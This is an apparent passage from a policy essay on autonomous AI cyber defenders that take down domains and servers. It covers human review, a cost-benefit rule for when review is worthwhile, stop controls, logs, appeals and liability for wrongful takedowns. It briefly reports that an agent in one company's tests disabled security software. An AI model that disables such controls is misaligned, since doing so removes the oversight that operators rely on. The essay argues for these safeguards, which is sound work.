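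Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that 236 cadets at the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than similar members of the public in a target-identification task. They suggest that military education and experience with AI may reduce the bias, but they could not prove it. They also cite a research review in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct takedown proposals in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong, so improving the software may weaken the human review.

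Reviewers also reject correct proposals. *SIR-Bench* (2026) cites operational data in which security analysts working under time pressure recognised 85 to 90 per cent of real attacks and 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms. The study's AI agent recognised 97 per cent of the attacks and 73 per cent of the false alarms. In a mathematical model in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), moving from minimal to full human review cut the rate of false alarms that led to action from 12.6 to 0.7 per cent, but also cut the share of attacks detected from 97.1 to 88.5 per cent. Detection fell because the model assumes that analysts recognise 90 per cent of attacks, which is within the range *SIR-Bench* cites.

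*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study in a working security centre, describes seven cases in which an AI assistant called an alert malicious and the analyst overruled it. Only one was a clear error by the assistant. It had read a reference link about a type of malware and reported that malware as present on the computer, though nothing connected the two. The analyst caught the error by checking the assistant's claim against the evidence. A reviewer who saw only the assistant's summary would probably have missed it.

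The design of the review therefore matters as much as the decision to have one. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI if they must commit to their own answer before seeing its recommendation. The AI's explanations can make over-reliance worse, and help mainly when they are easy to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. So a takedown reviewer should start with independent facts, such as who else uses the domain, and be able to reject a proposal with one click.

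Asking for approval less often may also help. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's overall plans but only 3 per cent of its individual requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably turned down as a matter of taste, but the higher rate suggests that people were reading them. Two good reviewers might be more useful checking ten important proposals a day than a thousand small ones.

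None of this research measures how well people review takedowns. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that little research examines analysts' decisions when one kind of mistake is far more serious than the other. Someone deciding whether to suspend a domain that a million people use is in that position.

### A rule for comparing action with review

A simple calculation can show when review is worth its cost. Suppose a system has flagged a target and proposes to act on it. The calculation needs seven quantities:

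- *p*, the chance that this target is malicious, given all the evidence;
- *B*, the harm the takedown prevents if the target is malicious;
- *C*, the harm it causes if the target is innocent;
- *d*, the share of *B* lost while waiting for review;
- *w*, the share of malicious targets that the reviewer wrongly rejects;
- *r*, the share of innocent targets that the reviewer catches;
- *k*, the cost of the review itself.

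In the earlier base-rate calculation, *p* was the share of all domains that are malicious. Here it describes one target the system has already flagged.

If the system acts alone, the expected benefit is *pB* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting is better than doing nothing when *pB* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*.

If a person reviews the proposal, some of the benefit disappears through delay and wrongful rejection. Some of the harm disappears too, because the reviewer catches some of the mistakes. The expected value of acting after review is:

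*p*(1 − *w*)(1 − *d*)*B* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*C* − *k*

Subtracting this from the value of acting alone shows that acting alone is better when:

*pB*[1 − (1 − *w*)(1 − *d*)] + *k* > (1 − *p*)*rC*

The left side is what review costs, in lost benefit and the reviewer's time. The right side is the harm that review prevents.

Suppose the system is 98 per cent likely to be right, and a correct takedown prevents $10,000 of harm. The case is fairly urgent, so waiting for human review loses 30 per cent of that benefit. The reviewer blocks 2 per cent of correct takedowns and 80 per cent of mistaken ones, and each review costs $50. One possible target is a server with a single customer, who would lose $2,000 if the system were wrong. Another is a domain shared by many unrelated people, who would lose $5 million in total.

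| | Single server | Shared domain |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the target is innocent (*C*) | $2,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Cost of review | $3,127 | $3,127 |
| Harm that review prevents | $32 | $80,000 |
| Expected value of acting alone | $9,760 | −$90,200 |
| Expected value of acting after review | $6,665 | −$13,327 |

The system may act alone against the single server, because review would cost about a hundred times what it saves. Nobody should suspend the shared domain on this evidence, even with human approval. Review prevents far more harm there than it costs, but the reviewer fails to catch one innocent target in five, and at this scale that still leaves an expected loss of about $13,300 from acting.

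The defender needs a narrower option. If the company that runs the shared domain can delete only the malicious name under it, a mistake might again cost a single customer $2,000. The best response in the second case is then to contact that company at once, which a system could do by itself.

#### How the answer changes

With these figures, the system should act alone if a mistake would cost less than about $195,000. If a mistake would cost between $195,000 and about $1.67 million, it should act only after review. Above that, the takedown isn't worth doing even after review. These limits depend heavily on the other estimates.

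In a non-urgent case where waiting loses only 1 per cent of the benefit, the lower limit falls from $195,000 to about $21,000. A defender therefore has much less reason to act alone against a booter than against spreading malware, even with equally good evidence.

The limit also falls sharply as the evidence gets weaker, to about $36,000 if *p* is 0.9 instead of 0.98. A system's own confidence score is a poor substitute for *p*. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* simulated a stricter policy that let the model act only at a confidence of 0.95 or more. About 1.3 of its 14 actions a day, or 9 per cent, were still wrongful. Under the looser policy, 2 of 16 were wrongful, so raising the threshold helped only a little. An operator should estimate *p* from how often similar decisions proved right in the same setting, with malicious targets equally common.

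With these figures, review can be the best of the three options only if the reviewer catches at least about 32 per cent of mistakes. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6 per cent. At that rate, acting alone is best when the possible harm is small enough for the takedown to be worthwhile, and doing nothing is best when the harm is larger.

An organisation should not use human approval to justify a risky takedown unless it can show that its reviewers catch mistakes. It could test them by occasionally inserting a harmless target among the proposed takedowns, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and blocking the takedown if a reviewer approves it.

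### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts harm to an innocent target but not harm to people who share a correctly identified target. Suppose a network blocks the address that the invented botnet's server shares with 300 small businesses, and each business loses $100. Even if the defender is certain that the server belongs to the botnet, the block causes $30,000 of harm, three times the $10,000 it prevents.

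If *S* is the loss to people who share the target, acting is worthwhile only when *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C* + *S*, where *C* covers only the additional harm if the target itself is innocent. A reviewer who checks only whether the server is malicious will be right that it is and approve the block, but will prevent none of the damage to the businesses that share it. The No-IP outage was a failure of this kind.

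The rule also treats each mistake as independent. Software can repeat one error against every target that looks similar, so a system with a small error rate in testing may carry out hundreds of wrongful takedowns in an hour. That many outages may overwhelm the people who have to fix them, even though a few would be easy to repair.

Reviewers can make the same mistakes as the software, just as two detectors can make the same mistakes as each other. A reviewer who looks at the same evidence as the software might catch 80 per cent of its mistakes overall but hardly any that involve new businesses. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether a language model has a similar problem and relies too much on another program's assurances.

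The calculation cannot easily account for rights and consent. A clinic that loses its website did not agree to bear the risk, and it may gain nothing from the botnet's disappearance. The rule would still let a defender harm the clinic whenever other people gained enough. Courts do not normally allow one person to take another's property on that basis. The same objection applies when a takedown helps the owner, as when a defender removes malware from a dentist's computer without asking.

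The party seeking a takedown will often also supply the numbers. Microsoft told the court that legitimate No-IP users would hardly notice, which amounts to putting *C* close to zero. Someone with no stake in the operation should check the estimate, particularly if most of the harm would fall on third parties.

A favourable result also does not create legal authority. Under the August memorandum, a participating company needs written government approval for each operation, even if it calculates that waiting is wasteful. The decision rule is useful for choosing among actions that are already lawful.

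### Permission in advance

Roberto Baldoni, the founding head of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, proposes in an essay for the policy institute CEPA that governments decide in advance when a company may intervene without asking permission. The company could then take narrow, reversible measures on systems it controls, such as revoking access, isolating resources or suspending a program. Public authorities would take over if containing an attack required more than that.

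Baldoni applies the same principle to AI defenders. A defensive agent may need to block connections, cancel login credentials, isolate machines or redirect traffic almost instantly to keep up with a fast attack, so governments should approve limited categories of such actions beforehand. Entering an adversary's system, or any system in another country, would still require government authorisation.

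The decision rule largely supports this. A narrow measure affects few people and a reversible one does not affect them for long, so both reduce *C*. Acting on one's own system also avoids most of the problems of consent. The proposal requires all of these conditions together, which seems right because each is a weak safeguard alone. For example, the .com registry acts on its own system when it suspends a domain, but suspending a single domain could disconnect millions of people.

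"Narrow" and "reversible" need definitions that software can apply. For example, a government or company could forbid the system to block any IP address that hosts more than a set number of websites, or an unknown number. An action should count as reversible only if someone will actually reverse it or it ends by itself. Italy's piracy blocks were easy to lift, yet many innocent domains stayed blocked for months, and the No-IP redirection took days to undo.

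The proposal also depends on public officials who can judge the assessments companies give them. Baldoni warns that without enough technical capacity to do this, public authority "exists only on paper".

#### The case for more autonomy

Supporters of wider autonomy can argue that Baldoni's limits leave attackers too much time. Dotterrer and colleagues write that defenders must now respond to attacks that advance as fast as a language model produces text. The authorities will also always be behind if booters return within two days and the next round of seizures takes almost five months. A system that found each new domain within an hour and had it suspended might keep booters offline.

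The best argument for letting a system act alone outside its owner's network may be that it could carry out takedowns continuously. Past takedowns had disappointing results, but they were occasional, so they don't show what continuous ones would achieve. Vu and colleagues suggest that dispersing the most committed operators might take more waves of takedowns. But nobody has tested this, and the second wave they studied achieved little. Customers might also move to services that are harder to reach. A name that resembles a seized domain could belong to someone innocent, so the system would need more evidence than the resemblance.

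Supporters can also point to the evidence on human review. A tired employee who approves 97 per cent of requests may add delay and very little protection, whereas automated checks don't get tired. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act. An official who fears blame may wait while an attack spreads, even if acting would do less harm.

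These arguments justify replacing poor review with better review, such as an independent automated check or a person who makes fewer decisions, but not removing review from actions that could disconnect thousands of people. When *C* is very large, even a small chance of error is too much, and acting faster does not reduce that chance.

#### The case against any

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions in security-critical operations. It credits human analysts with understanding context, recognizing new kinds of threat and being ethically accountable. Dotterrer and colleagues describe a "control deficit", a growing gap between what AI agents can do and people's ability to direct them responsibly. They argue that technical weaknesses,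 mistrust, inadequate rules and the risk of escalation reinforce one another, so solving only one may achieve little.

Opponents might add that limited permissions tend to expand. A company that lets software block addresses for ten minutes may later allow an hour, then a day, because nothing has gone wrong so far. But a good record with ten-minute blocks would be weak evidence that day-long blocks are safe, since those affect more people for longer.

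There is good reason to require new evidence each time a system's permission grows, but less reason to forbid the smallest actions. If software disconnects a laptop by mistake, an employee loses some working time, whereas waiting for approval to disconnect an infected one could let malware spread through the company. Even *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, whose automatic policy missed many attacks, recommends automating a narrow set of actions when confidence is high and the potential for damage is low.

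### Matching approval to the action

The table combines the decision rule with the limits of law and consent. It assumes the system has good evidence about the target and a legal right to act. If the system can't establish who else depends on the target, it should ask a person.

| Action | Whose system or property | Reach | Undoing it | Approval it warrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an infected laptop | The defender's own | One employee | Minutes | Standing authority |
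| Block an address with no other known users for ten minutes | The defender's own network | People on that network | Ends by itself | Standing authority |
| Block an address that many sites share | An internet provider's network | Every site at the address, for all the provider's customers | Easy, but lost business stays lost | A person, and only if the host cannot remove the one bad site |
| Close an account opened for an attack | The service provider's system and the customer's data | One customer | Easy while the data exists | Standing authority for new accounts; a person for established ones, which may be stolen |
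| Suspend a new domain that infected machines are contacting | The domain holder's name | One holder, worldwide | Easy | Standing authority for the registrar or registry, if nothing else depends on the name |
| Suspend a hacked business's domain | An innocent holder's name | The business, its email and its customers, worldwide | Easy, but lost business stays lost | A person, after trying to reach the owner or host |
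| Redirect or transfer a domain that unrelated people share | Another provider's name | Thousands or millions of people | Possibly days | None is enough if the provider can remove the bad names; otherwise a court order and a trial on a small part |
| Seize a server | The hosting company's equipment | Every customer on the server | Slow | A court order, and a person to carry it out |
| Send a stop command to infected machines | Strangers' computers | Every machine that connects | Usually possible | A court order for one tested command, which software may then send |
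| Delete malware from infected machines | Strangers' computers | Every machine that connects | Hard or impossible | A court order that identifies the files, and a person to approve each batch |
| Disrupt a criminal's server abroad | The criminal's, or that of an innocent host | Often unknown | Depends on the method | Written government approval of each operation, and a person to approve each new target |

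## Stopping the system and undoing its errors

On 6 February 2025, a Cloudflare staff member responding to a routine complaint about a phishing page on R2, the company's storage service, mistakenly disabled the gateway that handles every request to R2. They should have disabled only the part that held the page. All of R2 stopped working for 59 minutes, and several other Cloudflare products failed with it.

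The staff member disabled the gateway at 08:12, and customers lost service two minutes later, according to Cloudflare's timeline (2025). Alarms went off at 08:17, but engineers did not connect the outage with the phishing complaint until 08:42. They then discovered they had no direct way to reverse the action, and their usual administration tool was down because it relied on R2. A team with deeper access had to turn the gateway back on, and service returned at 09:13.

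The engineers spent about half the outage finding the cause and the other half reversing it. A person made this mistake on the company's own systems while its engineers were on call. If an AI defender made the same mistake on a stranger's server, the repair would probably take much longer.

### Before launch

Developers can first test a defensive agent in a simulated network. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for such an agent, also tests each containment measure on an up-to-date copy of the network before using it on the real one. This test might show, for example, that the agent is about to quarantine the only working DNS server. For each action it proposes, the agent must write a script that lets an analyst undo the action with one click. It can take only reversible actions without human approval.

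This suits a bank that can map its own network, but nobody has a copy of the internet that shows whose email depends on which domain.

For takedowns on other people's networks, a trial run is more informative. The system receives real data and records what it would have taken down, but takes no action. People can then investigate the targets it chose, and check them again weeks later when more evidence is available. If the trial includes 1,000 confirmed harmless domains a day, it will reach the 30,000 needed to show a false-positive rate below 0.01 per cent in about a month. A trial run can reveal wrong targets but not a failure in carrying out the takedown, such as the collapse of Microsoft's forwarding in the No-IP case.

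The system also needs a list of infrastructure it must never touch, including hospital networks, addresses that many sites share, other defenders' sinkholes and the tools for reversing a takedown. Cloudflare already had checks to stop staff from accidentally blocking its internal hostnames, but they did not cover disabling a product that ran in an internal account. After the outage, it changed its software to refuse such requests.

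However, criminals who break into a protected server could attack from it without fear of a takedown. *RFC 9132*, an internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, addresses a similar problem. It lets a network under a denial-of-service attack ask another network, such as its internet provider, to filter the traffic. If the attack seems to come from an address on the list of accepted sources, the provider's system reports a conflict, and the standard recommends a way to alert an administrator. A takedown system could also alert a person, and leave the protected server alone until that person decides whether to take it down.

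### While the system is running

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) borrows an idea from the regulation of self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only under defined conditions. It proposes letting a defensive AI system act autonomously only if people can limit its actions, interrupt them, recover from them and reconstruct them from evidence. The paper's example audit of two kinds of failure shows how an auditor could apply these conditions, but not how well they would prevent harm.

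#### Caps and a staged start

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes AI agents that fix problems on large networks. The design limits how many devices one action can affect, how often an agent can act and how many devices it can affect at once. Each agent can work only on assigned devices and gains authority as it proves reliable.

A takedown system needs to cap the number of people affected as well as the number of targets. A limit of 20 blocked addresses would not have prevented Italy's block on a single shared Cloudflare address.

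Caps can also help an attacker, who might use up the day's allowance with decoys before launching the real attack. The system should therefore pass cases beyond the cap to a person instead of dropping them. An operator can start with a low cap and raise it in stages, waiting long enough at each stage for complaints to arrive. In Cloudflare's case a few minutes would have been enough, but customers of a small website may take days to report a problem.

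#### A stop control that works

Stopping the system does not undo its takedowns. If an operator shuts down an agent that has blocked 50 addresses, the blocks stay in place and the agent can no longer lift them. The stop control should therefore prevent new actions, let existing ones expire and keep the records available. A separate control should reverse everything the agent has done since a chosen time.

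Under *RFC 9132*, the provider's server stops filtering when a request expires, even if the computer that made the request has crashed. But the standard also lets a network prepare requests that take effect only if it loses contact with the provider, since an attack might cut the connection. If a takedown agent used that option, an operator who disconnected it in an emergency could trigger new blocks.

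The agent must not be able to disable its own stop control, since an agent in Irregular's tests disabled security software. Baldoni points out in the CEPA essay that the company hosting an AI agent may have direct technical control over it that governments lack. The company could cancel the agent's credentials from a system the agent cannot reach. It should practise doing this and then restoring a test website, because Cloudflare discovered during an outage that its repair tool was broken.

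#### Logs

The log should record each target, the evidence, the legal authority, the time and how to reverse the action. The people who run the affected services should see these entries as they appear. Cloudflare's engineers might have found the cause sooner if their alarms had shown that someone had just disabled a product.

The system must also be unable to alter its log or take down the storage that holds it. The R2 outage disrupted Cloudflare's delivery of customers' logs, and some delivery jobs lost up to 13.6 per cent of their data.

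### Eight guardrails for AI operations

An August 2026 essay in Just Security, by a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes eight guardrails for AI systems under that month's White House memorandum. Four are mainly technical and four mainly political.

| Guardrail | Kind | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Technical | Realistic, secure simulations of computer networks |
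| Certification | Political | Senior officials certify that the system is fit for use and political leaders that its use is appropriate; congressional committees receive the reasons |
| Live monitoring | Technical | Monitoring during tests and operations |
| Means to intervene | Technical | Built-in ways to limit the system or shut it down, and trained operators |
| Tamper-proof logs | Technical | Records detailed and timely enough for a prompt review |
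| Fewer permitted targets | Political | Only those where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk |
| Stronger penalties | Political | Consequences for companies that break their contracts or act negligently or recklessly |
| Stricter reporting | Political | Disclosure to Congress when an operation exceeds its limits, with as much public transparency as possible |

Engineers can build the technical guardrails, but these cannot correct a bad political decision. If officials approve a hotel's hacked router as a target, an agent that works as designed will disable it and record the action accurately. The political guardrails also depend on the technical ones, because a company cannot report a breach that its monitoring missed.

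The reporting rule would add to the memorandum's existing duty to stop and report after a mistake, but those reports would go mainly to the government and Congress. The list omits the measures that would most help innocent parties: automatic expiry, notice to the owner of a wrongly disabled server, and a deadline for restoring it.

### Signs of a wrongful takedown

The software records a takedown as a success even when the target was innocent, so defenders can't identify wrongful takedowns from its statistics. They have to look for signs that ordinary people were using the target.

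The traffic reaching a sinkhole is some of the best evidence of whether a domain has a legitimate use. In the invented botnet, each bot makes the same kind of connection every ten minutes. If the sinkhole instead receives requests for different pages at irregular times, as it would from real customers, or other companies' mail servers try to deliver email to it, the domain is probably legitimate.

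When a registry suspends a domain, the evidence is weaker. The registry can count failed lookups, but many come from bots. Lookups for the domain's mail server more strongly suggest legitimate use, especially if they come from many networks that have no infected machines. A hosting company can check whether customers who logged in or paid before the attack have disappeared. All these comparisons require a record of normal traffic from before the takedown.

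The system could lift a takedown automatically when it detects enough of these signs. But a criminal could program bots to imitate customers, so the system should give more weight to users it had on record before the attack.

Complaints can reveal harm that traffic data miss. At Cloudflare, sales staff told the engineers that customers were seeing errors six minutes after the first critical alarm. An outside victim's complaint may take much longer to reach the right person, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety, as Italy's Piracy Shield showed.

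### Why victims cannot tell whom to ask

A shop owner whose website stops loading usually sees only an error message. The cause might be an unpaid bill, a broken server, a suspension by the registry or a block by some customers' internet providers. If the problem is a block on a shared IP address, the hosting company may truthfully say that its server works, and the registrar that the domain is active. Both companies may be unaware that the block was aimed at another website at that address.

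The takedown itself can also prevent notice from arriving. If a registry suspends a clinic's domain, email to the clinic's usual address stops working. The defender should phone the clinic or email an address at another domain, and should also notify the hosting company, which knows who else shares the server.

Where possible, visitors to the site should see a neutral page with a case number and the contact details of someone who can lift the takedown. The page should not accuse the owner of a crime, as the notice at mooo.com did. The defender may sometimes need to delay notice to protect an investigation, but a criminal whose server goes offline will know that something is wrong.

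### What a one-hour limit changes

Suppose a defensive AI mistakes a shared IP address for a command-and-control server at 8 p.m. on a Friday, and an internet provider blocks the address. The provider's customers can no longer reach the websites of 300 small businesses. One of the owners takes two days to find the right contact and report the error, and staff need another four hours to investigate.

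| Time | Without expiry | With expiry after one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 8 p.m. | The block begins | The block begins |
| Friday, 9 p.m. | The sites are still unreachable | The block ends |
| Sunday, 8 p.m. | The first report arrives | The first report arrives, 47 hours after the sites came back |
| Monday, midnight | Staff lift the block after 52 hours | Staff correct the system so that it does not repeat the error |
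| Total disruption | 15,600 business-hours | 300 business-hours |

Expiry prevents 98 per cent of the disruption even if nobody notices the mistake. An hour is a realistic limit, since *RFC 9132* recommends a lifetime of 3,600 seconds for its filtering requests, which the IETF considered long enough to avoid constant renewal.

The benefit disappears if the system can renew the block by itself. Under *RFC 9132*, a network can extend a request by sending it again. An AI defender relying on the same mistaken evidence could extend the block every hour, and the businesses would again lose 52 hours. A person, or a check that uses different evidence, should therefore approve any extension.

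If the target really is malicious, expiry lets the bots reconnect after an hour, so it works best when someone on duty can review the evidence in that time. Expiry does not undo a deletion, and its timing is less precise for domains, because other networks may still have a failed lookup cached after the registry has lifted a suspension.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests that an accountable person approve in advance a class of fast actions that can all be reversed within a time the organisation can tolerate. That test is sensible for an organisation's own laptops, but when an action affects outsiders, the time limit should depend on what those outsiders can tolerate, because a company could easily tolerate a week's interruption to someone else's shop.

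### Existing rules on notice and appeal

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) has a procedure for reversing mistaken removals, though it covers only copyright complaints. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, a hosting company that removes material after such a complaint must promptly tell the user who posted it. The user can send a counter-notice, stating under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The company must restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the copyright owner has sued.

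The waiting period gives the copyright owner time to go to court, but an innocent user loses at least two weeks. Another weakness is that a company doesn't have to notify the user to keep its protection from liability if it removes material because it noticed an apparent infringement itself. An AI defender that finds its own targets is in a similar position, so its victims would get the least protection if the procedure were copied. The DMCA's requirement that companies list a contact in a public directory would be more useful to copy.

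The EU's Digital Services Act has better rules on notice. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, a hosting company that suspends a customer for illegal content or a breach of its terms must explain why, no later than the day the suspension begins. It must describe the facts, say whether it used automated means and explain how to challenge the decision. These duties apply only if the company has the customer's electronic contact details.

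Online platforms, which make users' material available to the public, must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, which a platform may not make "solely on the basis of automated means". The law requires timely decisions but sets no fixed deadline. A customer who disagrees can go to an outside body, which has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases. That body's decision does not bind the platform. Small platforms are generally exempt from these complaint rules.

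Neither the DMCA nor the EU's Digital Services Act would restore a business's suspended domain quickly enough. The DMCA does not cover suspensions for malware, and its timetable would be too slow even if it did. The Digital Services Act's rules on giving reasons and handling complaints mostly do not apply to domain suspensions, because they cover hosting services and online platforms, and the Act gives registries and registrars as examples of "mere conduit" services.

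#### Domain owners' options

A domain owner mostly depends on the company that suspended the name to reverse a mistaken suspension. ICANN (2026) says its compliance staff can check that a registrar told customers how to dispute a suspension, but cannot review the decision or order the registrar to reverse it. The Registrar Stakeholder Group's *Registrant Protections in DNS Abuse Mitigation* recommends appeals through customer support or an independent reviewer within the company. It sets no deadlines and acknowledges that going to court can be expensive and slow.

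The registry for .org offers more, with a two-step process that its general counsel, Brian Cimbolic, described in CircleID's *A Responsible Domain Industry Needs a Responsible Registrant Appeals Process* (2020). The registry first reviews the case for free. By then it had reversed several suspensions this way, including some where new information showed that someone had hacked the domain. An owner who is still dissatisfied can appeal to a neutral third party for $1,200. The registry pays $700 and the owner pays $500, which the registry refunds if the owner wins.

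Demand for appeals may grow as registrars automate more of their work. ICANN's *Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025) recommends developing a rule that would make registrars investigate a customer's other domains after finding a malicious one. The report's three priorities do not include appeals for domain owners, although the NetBeacon Institute, which works on domain abuse, had proposed such appeals, according to CircleID's *A Targeted Blueprint for Tackling DNS Abuse*.

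In July 2026, members of the ICANN group working on the rule discussed a case in which such a check had apparently gone wrong. A message titled *when ADC leads to bulk suspension and sweeps in innocent registrants* said that a registrar had suspended many legitimate domains, that some of them did not belong to the account holder, and that the notice allowed no correction. Farzaneh Badii, who raised the case, made the modest request that registrars at least have to provide a complaint form. Lisse (2026) replied that the customer, who had registered at least 73 domains, should have known the risks and was partly to blame, but agreed that the new policy needed some form of recourse. This is one side's account of a single case.

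### Restoration within a set time

Registrars must already review well-founded police reports within 24 hours. The same deadline would be reasonable for a domain owner's claim that a suspension was a mistake. If software suspended the domain without human approval, the deadline should be shorter, because nobody has yet examined the case.

The registrar could restore an established business's domain as soon as the owner objects, unless a person finds a good reason to keep it offline. The DMCA does the reverse, keeping material down while the complainant decides whether to sue. Criminals will object too, so new domains should stay offline until a person decides. That is hard on a business that opened last month, but a 24-hour wait would still be much better than two weeks.

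Restoration time should run from when the owner first contacts any company involved in the takedown, even the wrong one, until tests from outside networks show that the service works. The defender must also withdraw the address or domain from every blocklist it was shared with, or other networks may keep blocking an innocent business after the defender has corrected its mistake.

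## Who answers for a wrongful takedown

Restoring a website does not recover the sales it lost while it was offline. Suppose an AI defender mistakes the domain of a small Ohio shop that sells baking equipment for a botnet's command-and-control server. The shop goes offline for three days, loses $6,000 in profit and pays a consultant $1,500 to find out why. Whether it can recover the $7,500 depends largely on who was running the defender.

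American law often leaves such losses with the victim. Courts are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that costs other people only money, and the takedown injured nobody and damaged no property. In December 1997 part of a Manhattan office tower's wall collapsed into the street, and a delicatessen half a block away had to close for five weeks. New York's highest court ruled in 2001 that the delicatessen could not sue those responsible for the tower, because a duty to protect every business in the neighbourhood from lost income would have no sensible limit. A takedown that disconnects everyone at a shared address raises the same concern. The baking shop has a somewhat better case than the delicatessen because the defender singled it out, but it would still be wise to look for a contract or statute to rely on.

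### A company with a court order

Suppose the defender belongs to a software company that obtained an ex parte order against the botnet. Under Rule 65(c) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, a judge may grant such an order only if the applicant gives security, usually a bond. The judge sets the amount to cover the costs and damages of "any party found to have been wrongfully enjoined or restrained".

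The bond is generally also the most a victim can recover, unless the victim can prove malicious prosecution, according to *214. Injunctions*, a page in an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual for government lawyers. Malicious prosecution means, roughly, that the applicant went to court out of malice and without good grounds, which a software error alone would not show. If the judge required no bond, the victim gets nothing. *Buddy Systems Inc v. Exer-Genie Inc*, a federal appeals court decision, calls this a "well-settled rule", and the Supreme Court repeated it in 1983.

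A bond that looks generous can therefore cover very little. If the order wrongly disconnects 300 businesses and each loses $7,500, they lose $2.25 million in total, and a $50,000 bond would pay each of them about $167. The judge also has to set the amount after hearing only from the applicant. In the No-IP case, Microsoft told the court that innocent users would hardly notice. An applicant that believes this will propose a low figure, so the bond is likely to be smallest when the applicant most underestimates the harm.

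The baking shop may not qualify as a wrongfully enjoined party, because it merely shares an address with the real target and is not a party to the case. According to *The Risk of a Preliminary Answer*, a party was wrongfully enjoined if it had the legal right all along to do what the order prohibited, and it usually needs a final judgment in its favour to establish this. It must then prove its actual losses. The applicant cannot normally avoid paying by dropping the lawsuit without the defendant's consent, because courts generally treat this as a decision against the applicant, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. But a settlement like the one between Microsoft and No-IP can end a case without a decision, and the customers who lost service have no part in the settlement.

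Microsoft dealt with part of this problem in the Waledac case. *Civil Cyberconflict* (Hiller, 2015) describes how the company named additional John Doe defendants to preserve the rights of any innocent owners whose domains the criminals had hijacked. One owner, Stephen Paluck, came forward and denied knowing that debtbgonesite.com was part of a botnet. Microsoft bought the domain and helped clean Paluck's computer. It also dropped another domain's operator from the lawsuit after that operator shut off the names the botnet was using. These outcomes were fair, but they depended on Microsoft's goodwill and on there being only a few innocent owners.

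A more recent order gives innocent parties a person to contact. In 2025 Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices. In its injunction in *Google LLC v. Does 1–25* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York asked hosting companies to move any unrelated content from the listed domains to new ones, tell its owners where it is now, and direct them to a named lawyer acting for Google. The baking shop would at least know whom to contact, but customers who typed its old address would not find it, and the instructions include no compensation for the shop.

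The shop might try suing the applicant for negligence, using an argument that Hiller reports Microsoft itself made in the Kelihos case. Microsoft argued that anyone who hosts subdomains has a duty not to let others use them to cause harm. If running a domain creates a duty to strangers, taking control of one should arguably create a duty to the people who depend on it. But Microsoft made the argument against a person and a company it accused of knowingly helping criminals, and a judge might be less willing to apply it to a company carrying out a court order.

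Government agencies do not have to give security. The restraining order that the FTC, a consumer protection agency, obtained in a case involving botnets states this exemption (FTC, 2009). If the government had asked for the order that disconnected the baking shop, the shop would have no bond to claim against and would have to sue the government.

### A company acting on its own judgement

A hosting company that let its own software disconnect the shop would cite its terms of service, which commonly exclude lost profits and limit damages to what the customer has recently paid. If the shop pays $20 a month and the limit is a year's fees, the shop could recover at most $240. Courts usually enforce these limits between businesses, though many states make an exception for gross negligence. A company might be grossly negligent if it left the system running after learning that it was disconnecting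 innocent customers.

An internet provider or security company that blocked the shop but had no contract with it has a different defence. Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act protects online services that voluntarily and in good faith restrict access to material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". It also protects those who supply the technical means to do so. In 2009 a federal appeals court applied this protection to the antivirus company Kaspersky, whose software had blocked programs from the company Zango. The same protection might well cover an honest but mistaken block on the baking shop.

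*Enigma v. Malwarebytes* limited this immunity. Malwarebytes, which sells security software, had begun to flag a competitor's programs as potentially unwanted. In 2019 the same appeals court held that the immunity does not protect a company that blocks a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons. In 2023 it also allowed Enigma to argue that labels such as "malicious" were false statements of fact. The 2019 ruling would not help the baking shop, which does not compete with security companies. The 2023 ruling might help if the defender had publicly called the shop's website malicious, because the accusation could cause harm beyond that of the block itself.

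Neither ruling settles what good faith means when no person chose the target. A court would probably look at the people who configured the system, and might doubt the good faith of a company that ignored repeated complaints. A shop could also argue that software acting alone does not "consider" anything objectionable, though the company would reply that it made that judgement when it wrote the rules. The immunity best fits less aggressive takedowns, because entering a stranger's server and deleting files goes far beyond restricting access.

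Even a shop that wins has to prove its losses, as *e360 v. Spamhaus* shows. Spamhaus, a nonprofit that publishes lists of suspected spammers, listed the Chicago email marketing company e360 Insight, and email providers that used the lists blocked the company's messages. Spamhaus stopped defending the lawsuit, and in 2006 the court awarded e360 about $11.7 million by default. An appeals court let the finding of liability stand but ordered a proper assessment of the damages. The trial judge reduced the award to $27,002, and in 2011 the appeals court cut it to $3, one dollar for each claim, because e360 had not produced reliable evidence of its losses.

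The case means that the baking shop should keep its sales records from before and after the outage, along with the consultant's bill. A business that opened last month, the kind classifiers are most likely to misjudge, has no earlier sales to compare and may be unable to prove what it would have earned. The case did not establish that blocklists are harmless or that Spamhaus was right about e360.

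### The US government

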